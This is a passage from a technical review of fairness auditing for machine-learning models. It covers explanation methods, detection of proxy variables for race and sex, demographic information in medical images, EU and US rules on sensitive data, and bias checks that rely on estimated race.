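| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how much a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes, affects the output. All the explanations made people more cautious, but only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores tended to reject the model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that explanations can confirm a suspicion about a visible signal but are poor at revealing a signal that nobody suspects. By contrast, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations and concludes that some may reveal unknown spurious correlations.

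### Explanations and biases already in the data

Papanikou and colleagues compared explanations with the gaps between men and women in the versions of their three census models that had sex as an input. They used LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which looks for a small set of changes to a person's inputs that would reverse the decision. They explained predictions for 100 people in each group and outcome category, or 50 in the smaller Louisiana dataset.

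| Measure | Adult | California | Louisiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap in favourable predictions | 16.5 points | 10.8 points | 25.6 points |
| LIME, difference in the contribution of sex | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| SHAP, difference in the contribution of sex | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| DiCE, difference in how often sex had to change | 43 points | 10 points | 16 points |

All the methods correctly indicated that the models favoured men, but their scores differed on how much. The Adult model had the second-largest gap, but SHAP gave it the smallest difference and DiCE gave it by far the largest. An auditor who ranked the models by these scores would get a different order from each method.

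The results for race show that an importance score can be nearly right about a model and still miss its bias. In the Adult data, the model gave white people favourable predictions 9.9 percentage points more often than black people, yet LIME measured almost no difference in the contribution of race (0.002). When the researchers trained the model without race, the other inputs still produced a gap of 10.2 points.

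Papanikou and colleagues also tested whether the highest-ranked inputs mattered to the model. They replaced inputs with their average values, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured how far the predicted probability fell. All three methods did better than a random order, which supports using them to find the inputs a model relies on. The researchers still advise caution, partly because a model's owner can make explanations look harmless.

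### Where explanations have helped

Explanations can be more useful when developers search thousands of them for unusual patterns instead of inspecting a few. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) did this with models for skin cancer, stomach and bowel disease, enlarged hearts and heart recordings. The software looks for unusual explanations, or unusual patterns inside the network, and an expert decides whether each reflects a medical feature or an irrelevant one. Once the expert identifies a few examples of a problem, such as sticking plasters in photographs of harmless moles, the software ranks the remaining images by how strongly they show the same pattern.

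The researchers found both natural and planted biases in all four datasets. They didn't have to name a bias in advance, but someone had to recognise it when the software presented it. A plaster is easier to recognise than a slight change in colour from a different scanner.

An ordinary heatmap shows which parts of a new image influenced the model's prediction, but not what the model learned from its training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trace a prediction back to specific regions of individual training images. In their experiments, this revealed small patches that the model had learned to use as a shortcut and that ordinary heatmaps had missed.

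Delzer and Bender tested whether explanations help repair biased image models. They used small datasets in which an irrelevant feature almost always appeared with one class, including in the validation data used to choose between models. Methods based on explanations generally worked better than the alternatives. The most consistent method was counterfactual knowledge distillation, which alters images just enough to change the model's decision and uses the altered images as extra training examples.

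This is better evidence for repairing a known bias than for discovering an unknown one. Most of the methods needed someone to label which images contained the irrelevant feature, and SpRAy, the clustering method described earlier, was not a reliable substitute for those labels. The validation data also contained too few exceptions to choose reliably between the repaired models.

### Whether clinicians notice a biased model

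A randomized study published in *JAMA* in 2023 tested whether clinicians recognise a faulty model when they can see its reasoning. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They reviewed case histories of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

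Participants saw two cases without AI, then three with a standard model and three with a deliberately biased one. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heatmaps, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, a sign of age, instead of the lungs.

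Without AI, participants were right 73% of the time. The table shows how their accuracy changed.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost when using the biased models (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped a little, but even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians less accurate than they were without AI. The biases were also crude. A heatmap that highlights bones in a patient with suspected pneumonia should be easier to question than one that highlights the correct part of the lung for the wrong reason.

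Other trials have found that explanations add little to AI advice, although they did not use deliberately biased models. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), 86 intensive care doctors prescribed doses of two drugs. AI advice strongly influenced the doctors, but adding importance scores did not increase its influence. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were were unrelated to whether the explanations changed their prescriptions, so asking users for their opinion is a poor test of whether explanations affect decisions.

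*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) reviews the wider evidence and rates only eight studies, or 15.7%, as having a low risk of bias in their design. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with AI predictions, then to 88.5% when heatmaps were added, but the second increase was not statistically significant. In another, 118 people without medical expertise found explanations based on altered images more understandable and trustworthy than LIME's. Greater trust helps only if the model is trustworthy, and clinicians in the *JAMA* study followed untrustworthy models.

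## Finding inputs that stand in for a sensitive attribute

Evaluators can test in four ways, ordered here from weakest to strongest, whether a model's inputs act as proxies for a sensitive attribute. They can measure how closely each input is associated with the attribute, try to predict the attribute from all the inputs together, try to predict it from the model's score or internal workings, or change the suspected proxy to see whether the output changes.

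### Why deleting the attribute does not remove its influence

Training rewards a model for matching the labels. If past decisions depended on race, a model without race can still match them better by giving more weight to inputs that correlate with race. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with clerks who set interest rates by salary and race but ignore postcode:

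rate = base rate − salary − race

Each input has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with higher values for higher salaries, white applicants and wealthier postcodes. Salary is unrelated to race and postcode, while postcode has a correlation of r with race. A model trained on salary and postcode alone learns

rate = base rate − salary − r × postcode

The clerks ignored postcode, but the model uses it to set rates. If r is 0.8, the model reproduces 64% (r²) of the original gap in average rates between white applicants and everyone else. It also charges more to white applicants in poorer postcodes, whom the clerks had not penalised. The result resembles redlining, in which banks systematically denied loans to certain racial groups based on where they lived.

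How much of the gap remains depends on the other inputs. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) deleted gender from the Adult data and trained a decision tree, a model that applies a series of tests to each person's attributes. The first test was on relationship status, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

### Checking each input separately

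For two numerical variables, evaluators can use the Pearson correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. For two sets of categories, they can use Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1:

V = √( χ² ÷ (n × (k − 1)) )

Here n is the number of people, k is the number of categories in whichever variable has fewer, and χ² measures how far the counts differ from what we would expect if the variables were unrelated. When only one variable is numerical, Grau and colleagues use clustering to divide it into categories, then calculate V.

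In the lending example, the correlation with group is 0.80 for the postcode index, 0.24 for income and 0.20 for years at the current address. The postcode index is the most likely proxy, but checking inputs separately can miss one. Suppose each person's record contains the results of two fair coin flips, and group A consists of everyone whose flips match. Neither flip is correlated with group, but the two together show exactly who is in group A.

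| First flip | Second flip | Share of people | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | 25% | A |
| Heads | Tails | 25% | B |
| Tails | Heads | 25% | B |
| Tails | Tails | 25% | A |

Suppose a model's two inputs are fair coin flips, and people whose flips match are in group A while everyone else is in group B. Half the people with heads on the first flip are in group A, and so are half of those with tails. The same is true of the second flip, so each input has a correlation of zero with group, but the two together identify everyone's group. A model that approved only people with matching flips would accept all of group A and refuse all of group B, yet both inputs would pass a check that measured each one's correlation with group separately.

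### Predicting the attribute from all the inputs

To catch such combinations, an evaluator can train a second model to predict the attribute from all the inputs and test it on held-out cases. AUROC is a better measure than accuracy because guessing "group A" for every applicant to the lender would be right 80% of the time. An AUROC of 0.5 means the second model got no useful information from the inputs, and 1 means it separated the groups perfectly.

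The second model has to be flexible enough to capture interactions between inputs. In the coin-flip example, a logistic regression that adds up a separate effect for each flip would have an AUROC of about 0.5, while a small decision tree would reach 1. A low AUROC may therefore mean only that the evaluator chose too simple a model.

A high result doesn't show that the original model does anything wrong. Datta and colleagues point out that, given enough inputs, almost any sensitive attribute will probably be predictable. A rule against using inputs that predict a sensitive attribute would prohibit most trained models.

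### Predicting the attribute from the score or the model's internals

If an evaluator can predict an applicant's group from the lender's score, the score contains information related to group. This isn't clear evidence of bias when base rates differ between groups, because even a perfectly accurate score would then help predict group.

Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, narrows the test for medical models by measuring the correlation between score and age only among patients without the disease. Because patients with the disease are excluded, the correlation can't arise merely because the disease is more common among older people. However, a model that used age because older people really are at greater risk would also give higher scores to older patients without the disease. The test can therefore show that the score depends on age or something related to it, but not that this dependence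 is a mistake.

A score or decision can also hide a proxy. In an example adapted from Datta and colleagues, half the applicants in every postcode are keen to borrow and half are reluctant. A bank approves the keen applicants from mostly white postcodes and the reluctant ones from mostly black postcodes. It approves 50% of each group, so nobody can predict race from its decisions. But the bank has used postcode as a proxy for race, and the black applicants it approves are the ones least likely to take the loan.

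Looking inside the model can reveal such a step. For a neural network, evaluators often use a probe, a simple model trained to predict the attribute from the network's embeddings while the network stays unchanged. A successful probe shows that the embeddings contain information about the attribute, but not that this information affects the output.

### Changing the suspected proxy

The most direct test is to change the suspected proxy, keep everything else the same and run the model again. In the linear version of the lending model, raising an applicant's postcode index from group B's average to group A's adds 0.40 to the score. With the coin flips, changing either flip reverses every decision, although neither flip is correlated with group.

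This test can create descriptions of people who may not exist, a problem that also affects Shapley values when inputs are correlated. It is also hard to apply to images, because no single pixel represents a patient's age. Finally, it shows only that the model uses an input, not that the use is unfair. Changing an applicant's income would also change the score, as most people would expect.

### A definition that requires both association and influence

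Datta and colleagues define a model as using a proxy if some part of it is associated with the sensitive attribute and also influences the output. That part can be an input or an intermediate calculation, such as a question in a decision tree.

They measure association with

association = 1 − [ H(P | Z) + H(Z | P) ] ÷ H(P, Z)

P is the result of that part of the model, Z is the sensitive attribute, and H is entropy, which quantifies uncertainty. H(P | Z) is the uncertainty that remains about P when we know Z, and H(P, Z) is the total uncertainty about both. The measure is 1 if P and Z perfectly predict each other and 0 if they are unrelated.

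Prediction must work in both directions for the measure to identify the specific use of an input. Suppose a city has four equally common postcodes, with only white residents in W1 and W2 and only black residents in B1 and B2.

| Part of the model | Association with race |
|---|---|
| "Is the postcode W1 or W2?" | 1 |
| The full postcode | 0.5 |
| "Is the postcode W1 or B1?" | 0 |

The last question might test whether a postcode is in a suburb. The answer depends on postcode but reveals nothing about race, so a model that uses this question is not using a proxy for race.

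Influence is the chance that the decision changes if we replace P with the value it has for a randomly chosen person:

influence = Pr( decision with own P ≠ decision with another person's P )

For the bank that approves keen white applicants and reluctant black ones, the answer to "Is the postcode W1 or W2?" has an association of 1 with race. Replacing an applicant's answer with a random person's changes it half the time, and each change reverses the decision, so the influence is 0.5. The postcode therefore counts as a proxy under the definition, though a comparison of approval rates would miss it.

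The software checks each part of the model and lists those that exceed chosen thresholds for both measures. A person then decides which uses are acceptable. To repair an unacceptable one, the software replaces part of the calculation with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least. In the Adult example, the repaired tree still used relationship status, but it had much less influence.

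The evaluator needs access to the model's code, partly because Datta and colleagues proved that no definition of proxy use based only on how inputs map to outputs can meet four reasonable conditions. One condition is that replacing race with a perfect substitute should still count as using race, and another is that a model whose inputs are unrelated to race should not count. Because their definition depends on how the program is written, two programs that make identical decisions can be judged differently, and a dishonest developer could exploit this. The method can also miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination.

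### Searching a linear model

In a linear model, Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, address the problem of weak proxies by searching all weighted combinations of the inputs. If the model multiplies each input Xᵢ by a weight βᵢ, a component is

P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every α between 0 and 1

The values of α determine how much of each term the component includes. Its two measures are

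association = Cov(P, Z)² ÷ [ Var(P) × Var(Z) ]

influence = Var(P) ÷ Var(model's output)

Association is the square of the Pearson correlation. Suppose the lender's three inputs are uncorrelated with each other across all applicants. The postcode term alone then has an association of 0.64 with group and an influence of 0.11. Adding a tenth of the income term and a fifth of the term for years at address raises the association to 0.73 and the influence to 0.12. The strongest proxy in this model is therefore a combination of all three terms, although postcode is the most obvious candidate.

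The search represents each variable as a vector. The angle between a component and the sensitive attribute measures their association, and the component's length measures its influence. Components with enough association lie inside a cone around the attribute, and the software looks for the longest component in that cone.

Finding the longest arrow exactly can be difficult, so Yeom and colleagues also replace its length with a simpler upper limit. This produces a second-order cone program, a standard type of problem that computers solve efficiently. The approximate search can raise false alarms, but if it finds no proxy above the thresholds, none exists.

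They tested the method on the US communities data used by Kearns and colleagues. After removing inputs that directly measured race, they trained a model to predict violent crime from 90 inputs. The strongest association between any single input and race was 0.73. A component combining 58 inputs had an association of 0.85 with race and an influence of 0.34. The predictions were more closely associated with race (0.65) than the actual crime rates were (0.48).

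The results were milder for the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to estimate a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. Yeom and colleagues did not have the real model, so they trained a linear copy that explained about 80% of the variation in its scores. No component whose association with race was at least 0.04 had an influence above about 0.04. There could still be a proxy in the roughly 20% of the variation that the copy did not explain.

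This method measures the model's score, so it can miss a difference between groups that a decision threshold creates. Suppose a linear model adds up a person's two coin flips, counting heads as 1 and tails as 0. Half of group A scores 2 and the other half scores 0, while everyone in group B scores 1. The average is 1 in both groups, so the score has no correlation with group. But if a lender approves only people who score 2, it accepts half of group A and nobody from group B.

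### Race in medical images

A medical image can carry information about a patient's race without a model using it, and this difference became a practical issue in medical imaging. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race, which radiologists had generally believed was almost impossible to tell from an image. The researchers also tried to predict race from other patient information that might explain the result.

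| Information used | AUROC for predicting race |
|---|---|
| Chest X-ray | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Chest CT scan | 0.87 to 0.96 |
| Mammogram | 0.81 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build | 0.64 to 0.65 |
| Disease labels alone | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Body mass index | 0.52 to 0.55 |

The networks recognised race with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on chest X-rays from datasets they had not trained on. In most cases, one-ninth of an X-ray was almost as informative as the whole image. The networks still recognised race after a filter had removed so much detail that radiologists could not tell the picture was an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues could not identify the features responsible, so a hospital has no obvious part of the image to delete to hide a patient's race.

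The result may not apply to every type of scan. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* examined ultrasound videos of the heart. Its models predicted age and sex accurately, but their predictions of race were weaker and did not transfer well between institutions. The models seemed to predict race by recognising other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

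Gichoya and colleagues suggest that diagnostic models appear to use their ability to recognise race, since other studies had found unequal performance. Their experiments don't establish this, because they trained their networks specifically to find race. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) trained networks to diagnose disease and then used probes to look for race, with an AUROC of only about 0.64. They also cite work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in the embeddings of diagnostic models as in those of a network trained on everyday photographs. This comparison is a useful control because the network trained on photographs can't have learned race as a shortcut for diagnosis.

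Sutariya and Petersen also cropped the images to the lungs. On a second dataset, this lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.62 to 0.59 with almost no loss of diagnostic performance. Reducing the information about race did not reliably make the model fairer, however. The average difference in diagnostic AUROC between racial groups fell from 0.078 to 0.068 on that dataset but rose slightly on the original one, from 0.033 to 0.035.

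### Shortcut testing

Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, designed an experiment to find out whether a model's information about an attribute causes unfairness. Since they couldn't easily change a patient's age in an X-ray, they changed how much the model knew about age:

1. Add a second output to the diagnostic network that predicts the patient's age.
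2. Train many versions. In some, reward the shared part of the network for representing age, and in others penalise it for doing so.
3. Use a probe to measure how well each version represents age.
4. Measure how much each version's true and false positive rates vary with age.
5. Check whether the versions that represent age more strongly are also less fair.

Each task had 125 trained versions of the model. In the table, a positive correlation means versions with more information about the attribute tended to be less fair. Effusion is fluid around the lungs.

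| Condition and attribute | Average age difference between patients with and without the condition | Correlation between information and unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, age | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, age, data altered to widen the difference | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, age, data balanced | About 0 | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne, age | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |
| Enlarged heart, race | Not applicable | 0.47 |

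The altered data show why a probe is not enough. Brown and colleagues compared models that represented age about equally well; probes predicted it with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance changed by about 1.6% per decade of patient age for models trained on the balanced data, and by 47% per decade for those trained on the data with the widened difference.

The models were much less likely to recognise acne in older patients, but the test did not show that information about age was responsible. The cause might be that acne looks different in older people or that the labels are less accurate. The evidence for a difference between acne and effusion is thin, though, because the correlation for acne (0.18, p = 0.07) is close to the one for effusion in the original data (0.22, p = 0.02), even though only the second is significant.

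For enlarged hearts, some versions of the model were fairer than the original and just as accurate, so the test also produced possible replacements. The test does not measure how much harm a shortcut does, and it requires retraining the model many times, which an outside auditor usually can't do.

### Erasing an attribute from a trained model

More recent studies leave the original network unchanged and remove information from its embeddings. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) erased the age, sex and race information that a linear model could extract from chest X-ray embeddings, then trained new diagnostic models on what was left. They measured underdiagnosis, the share of patients with disease that a model labels as healthy.

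With one set of embeddings, the underdiagnosis rate for patients under 40 was 16.7 percentage points higher than for the largest age group before erasure and 5.4 points higher after. With another set, the gap fell from 13.6 points to 10.1. This is evidence that the diagnostic models had been using information related to age. The gap between black and white patients also narrowed with the first set, from 9.5 points to 4.4, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. These comparisons come from only three training runs.

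The erasure was incomplete. With the second set of embeddings, a linear probe's AUROC for sex fell from 0.998 to 0.683, but a small neural network still reached 0.994. A developer who checked only with a linear probe would have thought most of the information was gone.

Accuracy might fall after erasure for two reasons. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so a model might take a shortcut and give high scores to any eye that looks old, which harms healthy older patients. But ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, so erasing signs of age might also erase signs of disease. Sharma tries to tell these explanations apart by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy patient of the same sex whose age is within two years. Age and sex are then almost no help in predicting who is ill. If erasure still lowers accuracy within these pairs, the erased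 information included signs of the disease itself.

Sharma tested six general-purpose medical and image models on eye photographs and chest X-rays, in 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease. Erasing age and sex information lowered AUROC in all 12, by up to 0.09. In pairs matched on age and sex, it lowered AUROC by at most 0.005 more than erasing randomly reassigned ages and sexes did. Sharma therefore attributes all 12 losses to shortcuts. In several cases, matching on age alone left a small loss that seemed to reflect real biology, but it disappeared after matching on sex as well.

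The test may be too insensitive to support such a uniform conclusion. When Sharma planted a weak disease signal in one model's age information, the measured effect was only 0.004, below the test's limit of 0.005. One of the eye datasets also had only 79 pairs, too few to match on sex. A strong overlap between disease and ageing looks unlikely in these cases, but the test could have missed a weak one.

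### When a proxy is also a legitimate predictor

The lender's postcode index might predict both repayment and group membership. Similarly, Brown and colleagues point out that removing all information about sex or skin colour could make medical diagnoses worse, because breast cancer is more common in women and melanoma is more common in people with lighter skin.

US law also allows some proxies. An employer can defend a practice that disadvantages one group if it can show that the practice is a business necessity. Datta and colleagues trained a model on Japanese credit records with gender removed, and found that the model's first test, whether the applicant was unemployed, was weakly associated with gender. They suggest that a lender could justify this test because unemployment affects a person's ability to repay. They also note that US courts have not treated voluntary characteristics such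 as hairstyle as proxies, even when highly correlated with race.

Grabowicz and colleagues object that predictive accuracy is too easy a defence, because a company could claim business necessity for almost any input that improves a model. They also warn that a model with many legitimate-looking inputs can often reconstruct a sensitive attribute from them. Accuracy is an especially poor defence when the labels record past discrimination. In the interest rate example, postcode makes the model more accurate only because it helps to reproduce the clerks' treatment of race. An employer can also be wrong to believe that a requirement is relevant. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion, although it had little to do with how well people did the job.

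Yeom and colleagues let the user exempt one input that has an accepted justification. The search then skips any proxy that depends on that input and is not much more closely associated with the attribute than the input alone. In the Chicago model, after gang membership was exempted, no remaining proxy had an association with race above 0.033. For the crime predictions, exempting any one input made little difference because other inputs could take its place.

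An exemption doesn't limit how much weight the model gives the exempt input. Grabowicz and colleagues would instead allow an input only the influence it has when the model is also trained on the sensitive attribute. The developer trains the model with race included, then averages each applicant's predictions over the different values of race. In the interest rate example, training with race included gives postcode a weight of zero because race already explains the clerks' decisions. Averaging then removes the effect of race, leaving a rate based on salary. If postcode also predicted the outcome among people of the same race, it would keep that part of its weight.

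This method separates the two roles of a proxy, but it requires developers to collect data on race and use it in training, which the law may restrict. It also doesn't show whether the remaining influence is fair.

People who agree on the statistics can still disagree about whether an input is acceptable. Grabowicz and colleagues describe graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied more often to departments that admitted fewer people. Department choice depended on gender, but the process was judged legal. In the causal approaches that Popoola and Sheppard review, department choice would be a "resolving variable", an input through which a sensitive attribute may acceptably affect the outcome. Someone who thinks schools or departments discourage women from certain subjects could reasonably reject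 that classification.

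## Checking for bias when the sensitive attribute is not recorded

To compare groups, an evaluator needs to know who belongs to each one, and many organisations don't have that information. The evaluator can instead estimate each person's group, usually from a name and address, or calculate the largest and smallest possible gap between groups. Both approaches give weaker results than asking people directly, but the law sometimes forbids asking.

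### Why the attribute is missing

Most institutions that carry out fairness audits have incomplete demographic data, according to Tomar's *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025). Some never asked for the data, some asked but were refused, and some have records that contradict each other.

Refusals can bias the sample as well as shrink it, because the people who decline may differ from those who answer. Suppose the invented lender surveyed its applicants after making its decisions, and everyone replied except half of the rejected applicants in group B. Group B's approval rate would appear to be 69% instead of 53%, and the gap with group A 9 points instead of 25. The same selection bias arises when outcomes are missing for rejected applicants.

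### US credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics. Regulation B, which implements the act, generally bars them from asking applicants about race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. A loan officer can't act on information the lender doesn't have, but without it the lender can't easily check whether its decisions differ by race. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) describes this as a basic tension, since fairness rules restrict the data needed to test for fairness.

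The ban has exceptions. Mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, according to *Comment for 1002.5* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency now responsible for Regulation B. For other credit, the Federal Reserve's *Equal Credit Opportunity*, a 2003 revision of the regulation, kept the ban but let lenders collect the information for a "self-test". In 2010 Congress also required financial institutions to collect data on small-business lending, and the CFPB's latest version of the rule sets a compliance date of 1 January 2028. If the invented lender made car loans in the US and groups A and B were racial groups, it would normally have to estimate the figures comparing them.

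A separate change in 2026 reduced the legal pressure to make such comparisons. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which took effect on 21 July, amended the provisions on disparate impact, discouraging applicants and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026), the bureau will no longer use disparate impact under the act. A lender whose model unintentionally disadvantages one group therefore faces less risk of action by the bureau.

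Both sides of the argument have gone to court. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers had sued over the new rule. The National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs, published the announcement. Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, reports that the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to strike down the rule New Jersey had adopted, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices.

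Some insurance regulators are moving towards more testing. Colorado's regulators, in a draft testing framework, and New York's, in a circular letter, anticipate that insurers without direct records of race may infer it by accepted statistical methods, according to Xin and colleagues.

### EU law after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data. These cover racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, trade union membership, health, sex life, sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. It is therefore harder for a developer to split results by ethnicity or disability than by sex or age, which are not on the list and are subject only to the ordinary rules on personal data.

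The AI Act of 2024 requires developers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses this obligation. Article 10(5) of the act let these developers use special categories of data for this purpose under strict conditions. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR* explains that a bank using AI to decide on mortgages could rely on this narrow exception, but a dating app could not, because dating apps are not among the act's high-risk uses.

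The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted Article 10(5) of the AI Act and inserted a new Article 4a. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. Under the act, a provider develops a system and a deployer uses it.

| Who may use special categories of data to detect and correct bias | Article 10(5) | Article 4a |
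|---|---|---|
| Providers of high-risk systems | Yes | Yes |
| Deployers of high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Providers and deployers of other AI systems and models | No | Yes |

The dating app could therefore now qualify, as could a bank that bought its lending model from another company. For these newly included organisations, the bias must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a permits but does not require them to look for such bias.

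The conditions carry over from the old exception. Using the data must be strictly necessary, and the organisation must meet all of the following:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective for the task.
- The organisation limits reuse of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art security, including pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
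- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Two of these conditions can make good testing harder. A developer that deletes the data after correcting a bias will have to collect them again to check next year's model. A ban on access by other parties, read literally, could stop a company from giving the records to an independent auditor.

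### Estimating race from a surname and an address

The usual method in the US is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Researchers developed it to study racial disparities in health care, and regulators later adopted it for lending. It combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname, taken from census tables, with information about where each racial group lives. Bayes' rule gives

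P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ [ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′) ]

Here r is a racial group, s is the surname and g is the area. P(r | s) is the share of people with that surname who belong to group r, and P(g | r) is the share of everyone in group r who lives in that area. The sum covers all the groups, so the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose that 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are black, and that one of them lives in a mostly black neighbourhood.

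| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people with the surname | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Residents of the area, per 10,000 members of the group nationwide | 1 | 6 |
| Product | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Estimated probability | 0.6 ÷ 3.0 = 20% | 2.4 ÷ 3.0 = 80% |

If the same person lived in an area that is home to 3 of every 10,000 white people and 0.5 of every 10,000 black people, the products would be 1.8 and 0.2, and the probability of being black would fall from 80% to 10%. A later version, BIFSG, also uses first names.

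The formula assumes that surname and area are unrelated among people of the same race. Xin and colleagues consider this implausible, partly because relatives who share a surname often live near each other.

An evaluator can then compare groups by giving each person the most likely label, or by counting everyone in every group, weighted by probability, so that the person above counts as 0.8 of a black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. In 2019, Chen and colleagues, whose work Xin and colleagues review, found that the measured gap can change considerably with arbitrary choices, such as the minimum probability for assigning a label.

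These choices have had large financial consequences. In 2013, the CFPB and the US Department of Justice ordered Ally, a car lender, to pay $80 million over discriminatory loan pricing. It was the first of several cases that relied on estimated race. Republican staff of a congressional committee later called the CFPB's method "junk science".

### How mislabelling changes the measured gap

The lending example shows how much wrong group labels can distort a bias check. Suppose the estimated labels put 400 members of group A in group B and 400 members of group B in group A, and that these errors are unrelated to whether the lender approved the person.

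| | Labelled A | Labelled B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly in group A (78% approved) | 7,600 | 400 |
| Truly in group B (53% approved) | 400 | 1,600 |
| Approved | 6,140 of 8,000 (76.75%) | 1,160 of 2,000 (58%) |

The measured gap is 18.75 points instead of 25. The labels are right for 92% of applicants, yet a quarter of the gap has disappeared. Most of the loss comes from group B, because 400 wrong labels make up a fifth of the smaller group but only a twentieth of the larger one. For two groups and random errors, the general formula is

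measured gap = true gap × (share of A labels that are correct + share of B labels that are correct − 1)

In this case, 25 × (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 18.75. With 700 errors in each direction, the labels would still be right for 86% of applicants, but group B's approval rate would appear to be 0.81 times group A's. The lender would pass the four-fifths test, although the true ratio is 0.68.

An evaluator who knows how often the labels are wrong can reverse the calculation to recover the true gap, but only if the errors are random. The same number of errors can produce very different results if they depend on the lender's decision.

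| Which 400 people in each group receive the wrong label | Measured gap |
|---|---|
| Random members of both groups | 18.75 points |
| Approved members of A and refused members of B | 0 points |
| Refused members of A and approved members of B | 50 points |

The last two rows are extremes, but milder versions of them could easily occur. Since the estimate depends partly on address, it is likely to mislabel members of group B who live among members of group A. If those neighbourhoods are richer, the lender will approve a larger share of the mislabelled people than of group B as a whole, which makes the gap look larger than it is.

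### Estimated race and car insurance in North Carolina

Xin and colleagues tested this with real names and addresses. North Carolina's voter register includes self-reported race, so they could compare it with BIFSG estimates for 1,851,858 voters in 100 ZIP codes. They matched each voter to the average monthly car insurance premium for a driver of similar age and the same sex in the same ZIP code. Every premium was for a driver with a clean record and good credit in a 2017 Honda Accord.

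The most likely label was correct for 81% of voters overall, but errors were much more common for some groups. The software labelled 9% of white voters as something else and 32% of black voters as white.

The researchers then calculated how much more each group paid than white voters did. To isolate the effect of mixing the groups, they replaced every premium with the average for the voter's self-reported group and repeated the comparison using the estimated labels. The table shows the results in dollars a month.

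| Group | Self-reported race | Effect of mixing alone | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 2.04 | 1.68 | 1.77 |
| Black | 2.66 | 1.71 | 3.42 |
| Hispanic | 3.55 | 2.52 | 3.32 |
| Other | 2.53 | 1.33 | 2.93 |

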